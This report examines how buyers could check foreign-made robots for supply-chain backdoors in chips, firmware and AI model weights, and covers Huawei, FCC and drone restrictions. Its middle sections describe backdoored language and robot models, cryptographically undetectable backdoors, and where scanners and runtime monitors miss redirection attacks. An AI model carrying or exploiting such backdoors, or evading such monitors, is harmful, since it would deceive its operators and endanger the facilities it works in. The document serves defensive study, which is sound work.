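Inspectors with a chip's original design can find most changes made in the factory. Inspectors with a robot's firmware source code can read it and check that the robot maker delivered the same program. Model weights have no design or source code to compare them with, and no existing method can show that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing a chip with its design

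A chip contains hundreds of thousands or millions of small circuits called cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation. The designer sends the factory a file that specifies which cell goes where. An inspector who has that file can photograph the finished chip with an electron microscope and check whether each cell looks as it should.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes a realistic test of this method by a German-led team. One group chose 40 changes to plant, ten in each of four real chips, and another group searched for them without knowing what or where they were. The searchers found 37. They also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one per 6,600, which is few enough for people to check by hand.

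All three misses and 360 of the false alarms came from the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometers. The computer that runs a robot's AI model typically uses chips with much smaller features, so inspection may work less well on them than these results suggest. The results are more relevant to motor controllers, which often use older types of chip.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files and looked for mismatches with the chips. This is a fair test of the comparison, but the team made the changes in random places, whereas a real saboteur would presumably choose the locations with care.

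*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026) reported a better way of comparing the same images. The method missed none of the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But the researchers found pairs of cells that perform different operations but look identical in the images. The 28-nanometer chip had five such pairs, and the 40- and 90-nanometer chips had one each.

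To demonstrate the risk, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small processor so that any program could use functions reserved for the operating system. This required swapping only two or three cells, depending on the version. The team did not manufacture the processor, but concluded that these images would not reveal the change. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, and a designer can avoid using those pairs with little overhead.

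The method destroys the chip, because the German team had to mill and etch away the silicon from behind to reach the cells. Photographing each chip then took between 23 and 53 hours. The pump-station utility could not install a chip it had inspected, so it would have to assume that other chips from the same production run were identical. That is reasonable if the factory altered the whole run, but not if someone swapped a few chips in one shipment. X-ray imaging can show this much detail without destroying the chip, but so far it requires a particle accelerator.

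Getting the design is a bigger obstacle for a mixed-origin robot. The American company that designed the main computer can check the Taiwanese factory's work against its design file, but the utility doesn't have that file. For a chip designed by the Chinese robot maker, the utility would have to get the file from the company it doubts. Both studies also assume that the design has no backdoor. If the designer put one in, the chip would still match the design.

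### Reading firmware and rebuilding it

Programmers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that the device runs. A reviewer with the source code can look for a secret password, an undocumented connection like the one on the Unitree Go1, or any other explicit path to a hidden function. Without the source code, an analyst has to extract the compiled program and work backward, which is slower and easier to get wrong. Either way, a reviewer who finds a flaw may be unable to tell whether someone planted it.

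Reviewing source code is of little use if the robot runs a different program. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that most users of open-source software download a finished program instead of compiling it themselves, and that it's hard to prove which source code a finished program came from. A dishonest maker could show reviewers clean source code and ship a different program. A hacker who got into an honest maker's build server could also change the shipped program without the maker knowing.

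Reproducible builds address this problem. The maker gives the reviewer the source code and the exact versions of the tools it used. The reviewer compiles the program independently and compares the result with the delivered file, bit by bit, leaving out the maker's digital signature, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key. If the two match, the maker's build process added nothing that the reviewer's did not also add.

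Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. A compiler may record the time or the name of a folder, and *Lila* (2026) describes such variation as a common obstacle. Engineers have to remove these differences before they can treat a mismatch as a warning. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) describes a weaker alternative called an accountable build, in which the maker leaves the differences in place and documents the reason for each. The reviewer then has to judge whether the explanations are true.

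A matching build can't reveal a backdoor in the source code that the reviewer overlooked. It also can't reveal a change inserted by a tampered compiler if both sides used that compiler, since both programs would contain the change. And it doesn't show that a particular robot is running the file the reviewer checked; attestation is needed for that.

The method is practical for large programs. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that the Chromium browser and the phone operating system GrapheneOS already have reproducible builds. It adds that users benefit only if independent verifiers repeat the builds and warn people about mismatches, and that very few such verifiers exist. Both programs have public source code, while robot makers usually keep theirs secret. A maker could let a trusted reviewer see the code in private, but that doesn't guarantee the builds will match.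 Huawei, for example, had trouble showing British inspectors that builds of its telecom equipment software matched.

Firmware reviews take less work after the first one, because for each update the reviewer can read only the lines that changed and rebuild the program. That makes the estimated 24 updates a year for the Ohio-built robot more manageable, provided all the suppliers cooperate. The radio may be the hardest case, because the robot maker might not have the source code for the radio chip's firmware.

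### Why reading weights doesn't reveal behavior

The AI model OpenVLA consists of about seven billion numbers, called weights. Ordinary code converts each camera image into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until the result specifies a movement. Each movement depends on a vast number of weights, and each weight affects many movements, so no single weight stands for "close the valve". An inspector can calculate exactly what the model will do with any one image, but can't try every image the robot might see.

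The code that runs the model is easier to check than the behavior the model learned in training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this learned behavior from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for.

Researchers can partly trace how a known backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted one that made language models switch from English to French or German in response to a trigger, then looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared with the trigger. Some patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, which an inspector would not.

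Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a task closer to an inspector's. They knew what harmful action a backdoored language model would take and tried to work out what would trigger it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. Better versions of this approach could be useful, because the utility might at least be able to list the actions it fears most, such as closing the main valve.

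### What the undetectability theorem covers

Some backdoors may be impossible to find even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

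"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, from an inspector who can run the model but not look inside it. The method uses digital signatures, which also protect firmware updates. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, which only the keyholder can produce. Finding such an input by testing would amount to forging a signature, which cryptographers generally assume is infeasible.

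In the other result, the inspector has much more to examine, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest company uses the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. A VLA model has dozens of layers and a very different structure.

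The paper concludes that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That conclusion is too broad for an inspector who has the weights of a modern robot model, because the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also isn't evidence that any model in use has a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. The authors suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would be detectable. But if the paper's assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that works on every kind of model.

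*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning data. It considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. The attack succeeds only if the model can learn a rule for recognizing triggers from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

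This argument helps less before an attack than after one, because an inspector who has never seen the backdoor activate has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result doesn't apply to a backdoor that a laboratory writes directly into the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to make a model safer without finding the backdoor. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand mathematical proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure. This would take far more computation than ordinary training, and it suits a company that only rents out computers rather than a laboratory that chooses its own data and methods, as those that publish robot models do. A buyer could also add random noise to the model's inputs, but that works reliably only if the buyer knows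 how much the attacker would change them.

### Scanners for backdoored models

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded several years of work on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions.

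Methods developed for image recognition often failed on language models, so good results on either are weak evidence about robot models. The program also found that models can develop exploitable weaknesses without any attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so a scanner may flag a model that nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem.

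In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models. It relies on their discovery that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce pieces of its training text.
2. It collects phrases that keep recurring in that text.
3. It ranks the phrases by how strongly they disturb the model's internal activity and make its answers more predictable.
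4. It adds the top candidates to ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

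The researchers had planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 models themselves, mainly with fixed phrases as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried sampling a model's memories to find a backdoor triggered by a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs related to the topic, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This suggests that Microsoft's scanner would have trouble detecting backdoors with less rigid triggers, although the experiment wasn't a full test of the scanner, which prompts the model differently and tries many settings.

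The utility couldn't yet rely on this scanner for its robot. Microsoft says it has not tried the scanner on models that handle both images and text, a group that includes every VLA model. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of bad behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one for fixed sentences and one for insecure code, but someone would have to design another for robot movements.

### Monitoring a robot model while it works

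Defenses designed for VLA models mostly try to detect a backdoor when it is activated instead of searching for it beforehand. Two of them look for a small part of the camera image with a suspiciously strong influence on the model. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) masks such regions and reconstructs the image without them. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses masking to restore normal behavior. Both papers report fewer successful attacks with little loss of ordinary performance, but neither method is designed for a trigger in the robot's verbal instructions.

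*TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector that learns what the model's internal activity looks like during normal work and raises an alarm when the activity departs from it. The paper compares it with TrustVLA and nine other methods in simulation, using a version of OpenVLA. The detectors were given normal runs of three tasks and tested on seven others.

| What the backdoor does | TMT: attacks caught | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: attacks caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
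|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| Makes the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The TrustVLA figures come from the developers of a competing method, so the figures need independent confirmation. But it makes sense that redirection is harder to catch than disruption, since a redirected robot moves smoothly and each movement looks normal. Redirection is also the bigger danger at the pumping station. If the robot did 20 tasks a night, a false alarm rate of 8.6% would mean about one or two false alarms a night, and staff might start to ignore them.

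TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks may also depend on first catching an attack on a familiar task. It makes two checks, and it uses an attack caught by one to tune the other. Without the tuned check, it caught only 15.2% of the gripper attacks on unfamiliar tasks. Even with both checks, the alarm for those attacks came an average of almost six decisions after the trigger appeared. Each decision covers a series of movements, so a robot could do some damage before the alarm.

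On a real robot arm, the detector caught every redirection attack in two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. This test was probably easy, because a simpler method that used only the robot's state did equally well, even though it had caught almost none of the redirection attacks in simulation.

*TMT* also reports retraining the backdoored models to ignore the trigger. Before retraining, the models almost never completed their proper tasks when the trigger was present. Afterward, they completed between 92% and 96% of them. But this retraining used pairs of images with and without the trigger, so it can repair a model only after someone has discovered the trigger.

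### Hardware, firmware and weights compared

If the utility can thoroughly inspect only one part, firmware is probably the best choice. The supplier can change it at any time, and a reviewer with the source code can answer more questions about it than about the other parts. For chips, the utility mostly has to rely on the designer's own checks. For model weights, a physical limit such as a lock on the valve gives more reliable protection than any current scanner.

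| | Hardware (chips) | Firmware | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could insert a backdoor** | Chip designer, factory, or someone who handles the design files or parts in transit | Robot maker, chip supplier, or a hacker who gets into the build or update process | Laboratory, software firm, or an outsider who poisons the training data |
| **When** | Before the chip ships | Before sale or in any later update | During the original training or any retraining |
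| **How many robots it reaches** | All that use the altered production run, or a few if someone swaps individual chips | A single chosen robot or a whole fleet | All that use the published model, or one customer's if the software firm adds the backdoor |
| **What an inspector needs** | Original design, an electron microscope and sample chips to destroy | Source code and a reproducible build | Weights and a scanner suited to the model, which still can't rule out a backdoor |
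| **How the owner removes it** | Replace the chip | Install clean firmware, if the device accepts it | Switch to another model, since retraining may leave the backdoor in place |
| **Whether an update reopens the question** | No, but a replacement chip does | Yes, every time | Yes, whenever the weights change |

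## What the telecom equipment bans achieved

The case of Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, offers the fullest comparison so far between inspection and exclusion. Britain inspected Huawei's products for almost ten years before banning them from its 5G networks, while the United States turned to exclusion early on. Neither country has published proof that Huawei planted a backdoor.

### Britain's inspection centre

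In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, led the hiring of its senior managers. The staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how the government guarded against the conflict of interest by paying for a yearly audit of whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors found no major concerns.

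Inspecting even a single supplier's products took a lot of skilled work. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, or about one per employee, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* still described the risks from Huawei as "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could give "only limited assurance", mainly because the centre couldn't show that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Huawei's headquarters had at first sent only part of the source code for its products, and every package it sent again in 2017 contained more code than the original.

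The inspectors also couldn't rebuild Huawei's software and get a matching result. They chose four products for a trial, and by the 2018 report one could be built repeatably. The board expected to extend the method to all products by mid-2020. A year after the report, no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks didn't have. The inspectors had not finished checking the other three products. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same source code. The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole build process.

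The code was poor. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had also given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which makes unsafe code look fixed.

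The NCSC blamed that last finding on failures in basic engineering and did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. Limited assurance did not mean that the networks were in immediate danger, because British operators restricted which outsiders could reach the equipment, and the inspectors knew its defects well enough that the NCSC could, as a last resort, tell Huawei how to fix them.

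The HCSEC Oversight Board saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the arrangement was working. It clearly worked as a test of Huawei's engineering, since the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. *Huawei*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, argues that this scrutiny made Huawei's products more secure, but that much of the testing may have been irrelevant if the installed code wasn't the code that was tested.

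Huawei was slow to respond. It rejected a critical report from the centre in 2016, then accepted the criticism and promised $2 billion over five years to improve its software development. The centre's oversight board called this a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credits the company with sustained progress on specific problems, including matching builds, but found no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

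A robot buyer would struggle to get even this far. Huawei took years to hand over all its code, even though a government was asking and it had a large British business to protect. The utility with one pump-station robot has almost no leverage over the robot's maker.

### How American chip sanctions changed the British decision

Britain banned Huawei for reasons other than the inspectors' reports. In January 2020, less than a year after the harshest report, the government chose only to restrict the company's equipment. Huawei could supply up to 35% of the outer part of a 5G network, such as the antennas and base stations, but nothing in the core, which manages calls and data for the whole network.

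In May 2020 the United States restricted factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC expected Huawei to switch to chips and design tools that British inspectors knew much less about, and concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

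The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* says that the board had no input into the decision. The board's own assessment hadn't changed. It still offered limited assurance, and it said this did not suggest that British networks were more vulnerable than a year earlier.

The same thing could happen to a Chinese robot. If the US cut off Unitree's supply of NVIDIA computers, the company would have to find substitutes, and a buyer's inspection of the old model would be of little use in assessing the new one.

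Removal is unfinished. In October 2022 the government legally ordered 35 operators to carry out the ban. BT, one of the largest, missed the end-2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network because some older 2G and 3G services still depended on it. BT had estimated its costs at about £500 million. The government estimated in 2020 that its restrictions could cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. The order doesn't require operators to remove Huawei equipment from their older mobile networks, so some may remain in use after 2027.

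### The American ban and the cost of removal

American officials decided much earlier that they couldn't trust Huawei. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee recommended keeping Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE out of government systems, and urged private companies to buy elsewhere. The committee's public report relied heavily on the companies' failure to explain their ties to the Chinese state, and didn't document a backdoor. The committee put other evidence in a classified annex. Huawei denied the allegations.

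The restrictions then arrived in stages:

- **2018:** Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios.
- **March 2021:** The FCC put Huawei and ZTE on its first Covered List. Covington's *FCC Bans Untrustworthy Communications Equipment from the US Market* (2022), a law firm's summary, explains that Congress had by then limited the use of federal funds for such equipment. Private buyers could still use their own money.
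- **November 2022:** The FCC stopped authorizing new telecom and video surveillance equipment from the two companies.
- **June 2026:** The FCC banned further imports and sales of equipment that it had authorized before the ban.

The FCC took a long time to stop sales of equipment it had already authorized. In April 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) complained that older equipment from listed companies was still eligible for use and quietly spreading across the American market. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) had by then created a procedure for stopping such sales without affecting people who already owned the equipment. The FCC used the procedure on June 26, 2026, in a notice covering equipment listed in 2024 or earlier (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026).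 If the FCC treats already authorized robots the same way, a laboratory could buy a Unitree G1 for several more years and then abruptly lose the option.

Removing installed equipment cost far more than Congress had expected. In December 2020 it set aside $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers, many of them rural, replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The carriers asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC put the full cost of the program at $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, so it could at first reimburse only about 40% of each carrier's approved costs. By early 2024 only a handful of carriers had reported finishing, and some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress covered the shortfall in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the money and repay it with the proceeds of a radio frequency auction.

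These costs support Alden's argument for acting before foreign robots are widespread. But a robot is easier to replace than a base station. Telecom equipment has to work with the equipment around it, so a carrier may need to replace several layers of its network at once while keeping its customers connected. The utility can send a person to read the gauges until a new robot arrives. However, a replacement robot may be harder to find than replacement telecom equipment. Carriers could buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, but China builds most of the world's humanoids.

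It's difficult to say how much safer the bans made American networks, because nobody can measure the attacks they may have prevented. Excluding a supplier ends its access through updates and maintenance. But the largest carriers had bought very little from Huawei, and the hacking group Salt Typhoon still broke into several of them.

### Uneven restrictions in Europe

The European Union left the decision mostly to its members. In January 2020 it published a non-binding "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G security. One measure is to assess how risky each supplier is, including whether a foreign government could interfere with it, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network.

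EU countries restricted telecom suppliers very differently. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks in 2020. Germany waited until 2024, when its operators agreed with the government to remove the two companies' parts from network cores by the end of 2026 and replace their management software in the outer networks by the end of 2029. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 EU members had adopted or were preparing laws that would let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had used such powers.

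In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making these restrictions compulsory by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The EU could designate countries and suppliers as high-risk, and mobile operators would then have three years to remove those suppliers' key components. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal before it can take effect.

The proposal could affect robots too. Its supply chain rules cover 18 critical sectors, including drinking water, so the EU might eventually be able to stop the Danish utility from using certain Chinese components, depending on which suppliers and components it chose to restrict.

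### Public evidence of Huawei backdoors

The public evidence consists mostly of press reports that outsiders can't check. The best documented case involves Vodafone's Italian network. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found what it called backdoors in Huawei home routers and other equipment in 2011 and 2012. One was a remote login service that remained on the routers after Huawei had said it was gone. Vodafone replied that the service was a common diagnostic tool that nobody could reach from the internet. Huawei described the problems as mistakes it had corrected at the time.

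This resembles the remote-access service on the Unitree Go1, although the Go1's service was reachable over the internet. In both cases the maker deliberately included the service, and the disagreement is about the maker's reasons.

Two other allegations are more serious but rest on less public evidence. American officials told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that Huawei could secretly access mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers build for police wiretaps. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. Former officials said the code copied data to China and then deleted itself. Huawei denied both accounts, and neither came with code or technical records that independent researchers could examine.

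Governments may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that Huawei is innocent. The British findings are stronger evidence, because the inspectors had intelligence clearances and looked at Huawei's source code for years. But they couldn't confirm that the installed software matched that code, and an update that deletes itself would be gone before an inspection.

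### From banning brands to banning parts

Until recently, a company could buy a Huawei chip, put it in its own product and get FCC authorization as usual. The FCC's *Chairman Carr Proposes to Strengthen Rules Governing Dangerous Gear* (2026) calls this the "component part loophole".

The FCC began closing it in October 2025 with a rule on modular transmitters, which Covington (2025) describes as self-contained radio transmitters that manufacturers typically build into other devices. Since December 26, 2025, the FCC has refused to authorize any device containing a listed company's modular transmitter if the transmitter is itself covered equipment. The FCC reasoned that authorizing the device would in effect authorize the transmitter inside it.

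In July 2026 it extended the ban to most electronic parts. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) defines a logic-bearing hardware component as any physical part, from a single chip to a whole subassembly, that does at least one of two things:

- It generates and uses timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and it uses digital techniques. The definition expressly includes digital telephone equipment.
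- It generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data, for example to compute, sort, store or transfer it.

The definition comes almost word for word from an older FCC rule on digital devices, except that it also includes parts designed to transmit radio signals. Almost any modern processor meets the first condition, since even a cheap one runs at millions of cycles per second. The FCC says the excluded parts are fixed, can't be programmed and don't use digital techniques.

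The rule has three limits. It applies only to parts from companies identified on the Covered List, including their subsidiaries and affiliates. It blocks a device only if the FCC would have refused to authorize the same device from the listed company itself. It affects only new applications, so products that are already authorized can stay on sale.

Industry groups objected that the term was too vague and that many of these parts have nothing to do with carrying a user's data. The FCC replied that a compromised encryption chip could lie dormant for years before causing harm, even if it never routes data. It also argued that manufacturers can check their suppliers much more easily than buyers can, which is hard to dispute.

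The FCC first used the rule nine days after it took effect on October 13, blocking a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency pointed out that HiSilicon markets its chips as "designed for the surveillance market" with built-in face detection. Face detection is an advertised feature that many camera chips have. The FCC didn't need to find a hidden function, because the rule depends on who made the chip.

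The FCC also did not explain how it discovered the chips. 赖 (2026) notes in *美国首次动用新规，搭载海思芯片的设备被拦截*, a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, that the applicants might have disclosed them or officials might have recognized them in the photographs of the device's interior that applicants must submit. Applicants have to confirm that their products contain no banned parts, but according to *Covered List Roundup*, no central list identifies every company whose parts are banned. For example, the Covered List names Huawei and includes its subsidiaries, but it does not name HiSilicon, which is one of them. The FCC has proposed requiring full parts lists.

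Keeping parts out of new products should cost less than removing installed equipment. 赖 reports an FCC estimate that banning every part from listed companies, including simple ones, would cost American businesses about $50 million a year. The removal program for small carriers costs about 100 times as much, although it pays for entire networks.

### The parts rule applied to a robot

The parts rule addresses control much better than the 65% cost test does. The table applies the rule to the pump-station robot. The entries for motors and batteries follow the FCC's examples, and those for lidar and ball screws are inferences from the definition.

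| Part of the robot | Would the rule cover it if a listed company made it? |
|---|---|
| Bare motor | No |
| Motor controller | Probably |
| Ball screws and frame | No |
| Battery cell | No |
| Battery management circuit | Probably |
| Lidar | Yes |
| Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular module | Yes |
| Main computer | Yes |
| Firmware supplied separately | No |
| AI model weights | No |

Suppose the Ohio software firm builds its robot with American legs but buys a $50 radio from a Huawei subsidiary. The robot passes the cost test, but the radio could keep it off the market under the parts rule. The FCC would first have to decide that it would refuse a robot like this if Huawei made it. Huawei's entry covers telecom and video surveillance equipment, and a networked robot with several cameras would probably qualify, since a dashboard camera did.

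The rule doesn't apply if the firm buys the radio from a Chinese company that isn't on the list, even though Beijing has the same legal power over that company as over a listed one. Two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had suggested banning parts from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The FCC declined for now, citing a lack of evidence in the record and practical difficulties.

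The robot listing of July 28 doesn't fill this gap, because it names no companies and the FCC applies the parts rule only to companies named on the list. So a Chinese robot maker that can't sell its new robots in the US could still sell motor controllers to a factory in Ohio, unless the list also names that company.

Excluding software leaves a larger gap for robots than for dashboard cameras. The FCC left out software and firmware because it had little support for including them and expected trouble enforcing such a rule, though it may return to the question. A robot with an American processor could therefore run walking software written by a listed company and accept its monthly updates. The FCC said it restricted logic-bearing parts partly because they can accept firmware updates after sale, but the rule doesn't restrict who writes those updates.

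## What the restrictions on drones and connected cars achieved

Drones are the closest precedent for robots because they also move, carry cameras and accept updates, and most of them come from China. American restrictions on drones began with one company in 2017 and covered every foreign-produced model by the end of 2025. The costs of these restrictions are fairly well documented but, as with the telecom bans, the security benefits are not.

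### From an Army memo to a ban on new foreign drones

In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market. The Army cited cyber vulnerabilities and told soldiers to uninstall DJI's apps and remove the batteries. It did not publish the research behind the order.

In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying or using Chinese drones, or any drone with Chinese parts that handle data or control the flight, such as flight controllers, radios, cameras and operating software. The ban on parts did not cover motors or batteries. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Hassan (2025), the Commerce Department put DJI on its Entity List in 2020, and a 2021 executive order advised federal agencies against Chinese drones. The Entity List restricts American exports to a company, and Commerce's stated reason for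 listing DJI was surveillance inside China, not a flaw in the drones.

The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended the ban to other federal agencies. *Senate Report 118-87* shows that the act applied to drones made or assembled by "covered foreign entities". The robot bill from Senators Cotton and Schumer uses the same term.

A year later Congress required the FCC to add products from DJI and its Chinese rival Autel to the Covered List unless a national security agency cleared them by late December 2025. The required review of DJI never started, according to Tom's Hardware. Instead, a group of agencies convened by the White House found that all foreign-produced drones posed an unacceptable risk, and the FCC added them to the list on December 22.

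The agencies' determination, published in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), made much the same argument as the later one on robots. The agencies added that the US needs to be able to build its own drones in wartime. They didn't describe a backdoor in any particular drone.

The listing also covered foreign-produced "critical components" and their software, this time including motors and batteries. The robot listing has no such provision.

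### The exemptions

The FCC narrowed the drone listing 16 days after issuing it. Wiley Rein's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications For Sweeping Prohibition Of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) explains that the FCC exempted drones and parts for a year if they were on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list or passed the 65% domestic cost test later used for robots. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended both exemptions to January 1, 2028, and removed the end date from Conditional Approvals.

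In June the FCC also released toy drones. The FCC (2026) published a definition based mostly on what the drone can do. A toy drone must:

- weigh no more than 150 grams and fly for no more than ten minutes
- stay within 100 meters of its operator
- have no camera, microphone, satellite navigation or internet connection
- have no attachment for carrying or dropping things

Even a drone with no camera and no connectivity can't come from DJI or Autel, so the maker's identity still matters.

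Foreign drones that were already authorized can remain on sale, and Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* reports that they can receive updates until 2029. But in July the FCC proposed banning further imports and sales of these drones if they have capabilities such as thermal imaging, lidar or swarming, although owners could keep flying the ones they already had.

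Companies have also tried to get around the rules. The FCC has started proceedings to revoke two authorizations held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* reports that the agency also proposed banning nine companies suspected of reselling foreign drones under other brands.

### How the Pentagon clears drones and parts

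The Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) list contains drones that military units can buy without separate security approval. It grew from five models in 2020 to more than 50 by early 2026, according to DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026).

Unlike the FCC's cost test, a Blue UAS assessment checks the product's security. According to Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors*, assessors examine who owns and controls the company, take the drone apart to trace its critical electronics, and try to hack it. Approved private firms now do some of this work.

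The Pentagon also clears individual parts, which other manufacturers can then reuse. Perry (2025), in *DCMA champions 'Drone Dominance' objectives*, explains that the Defense Contract Management Agency now runs the list and that inspectors check every component of a new drone against the approved parts. The drone is cleared if every component is on the list. Otherwise, only the unlisted parts need a deeper review.

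In a 2025 trial, the American company Titan Dynamics got a drone onto the list ten days after its first email. Inspectors rejected a few parts, but Titan replaced them and resubmitted the drone the same day. The agency says a full assessment costs at least $80,000, compared with $5,000 to $20,000 for a component.

Those figures come from the agency promoting the new process, and one quick case doesn't show how long a typical clearance takes. Defense Daily's *Limited Resources Limit DIU's Ability To Clear Commercial Drones For DoD* quotes an industry official who complained that the office previously in charge couldn't assess drones at scale. Titan's case was also mainly about finding parts with an acceptable origin, and ten days would be far too short for the kind of source code review Britain attempted with Huawei.

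A drone's clearance applies to one configuration. DroneXL notes that new firmware or a different radio takes the drone outside its listing until someone reassesses the change. This is the right principle for judging evidence, but reassessing every update would be a heavy burden when a robot is updated monthly.

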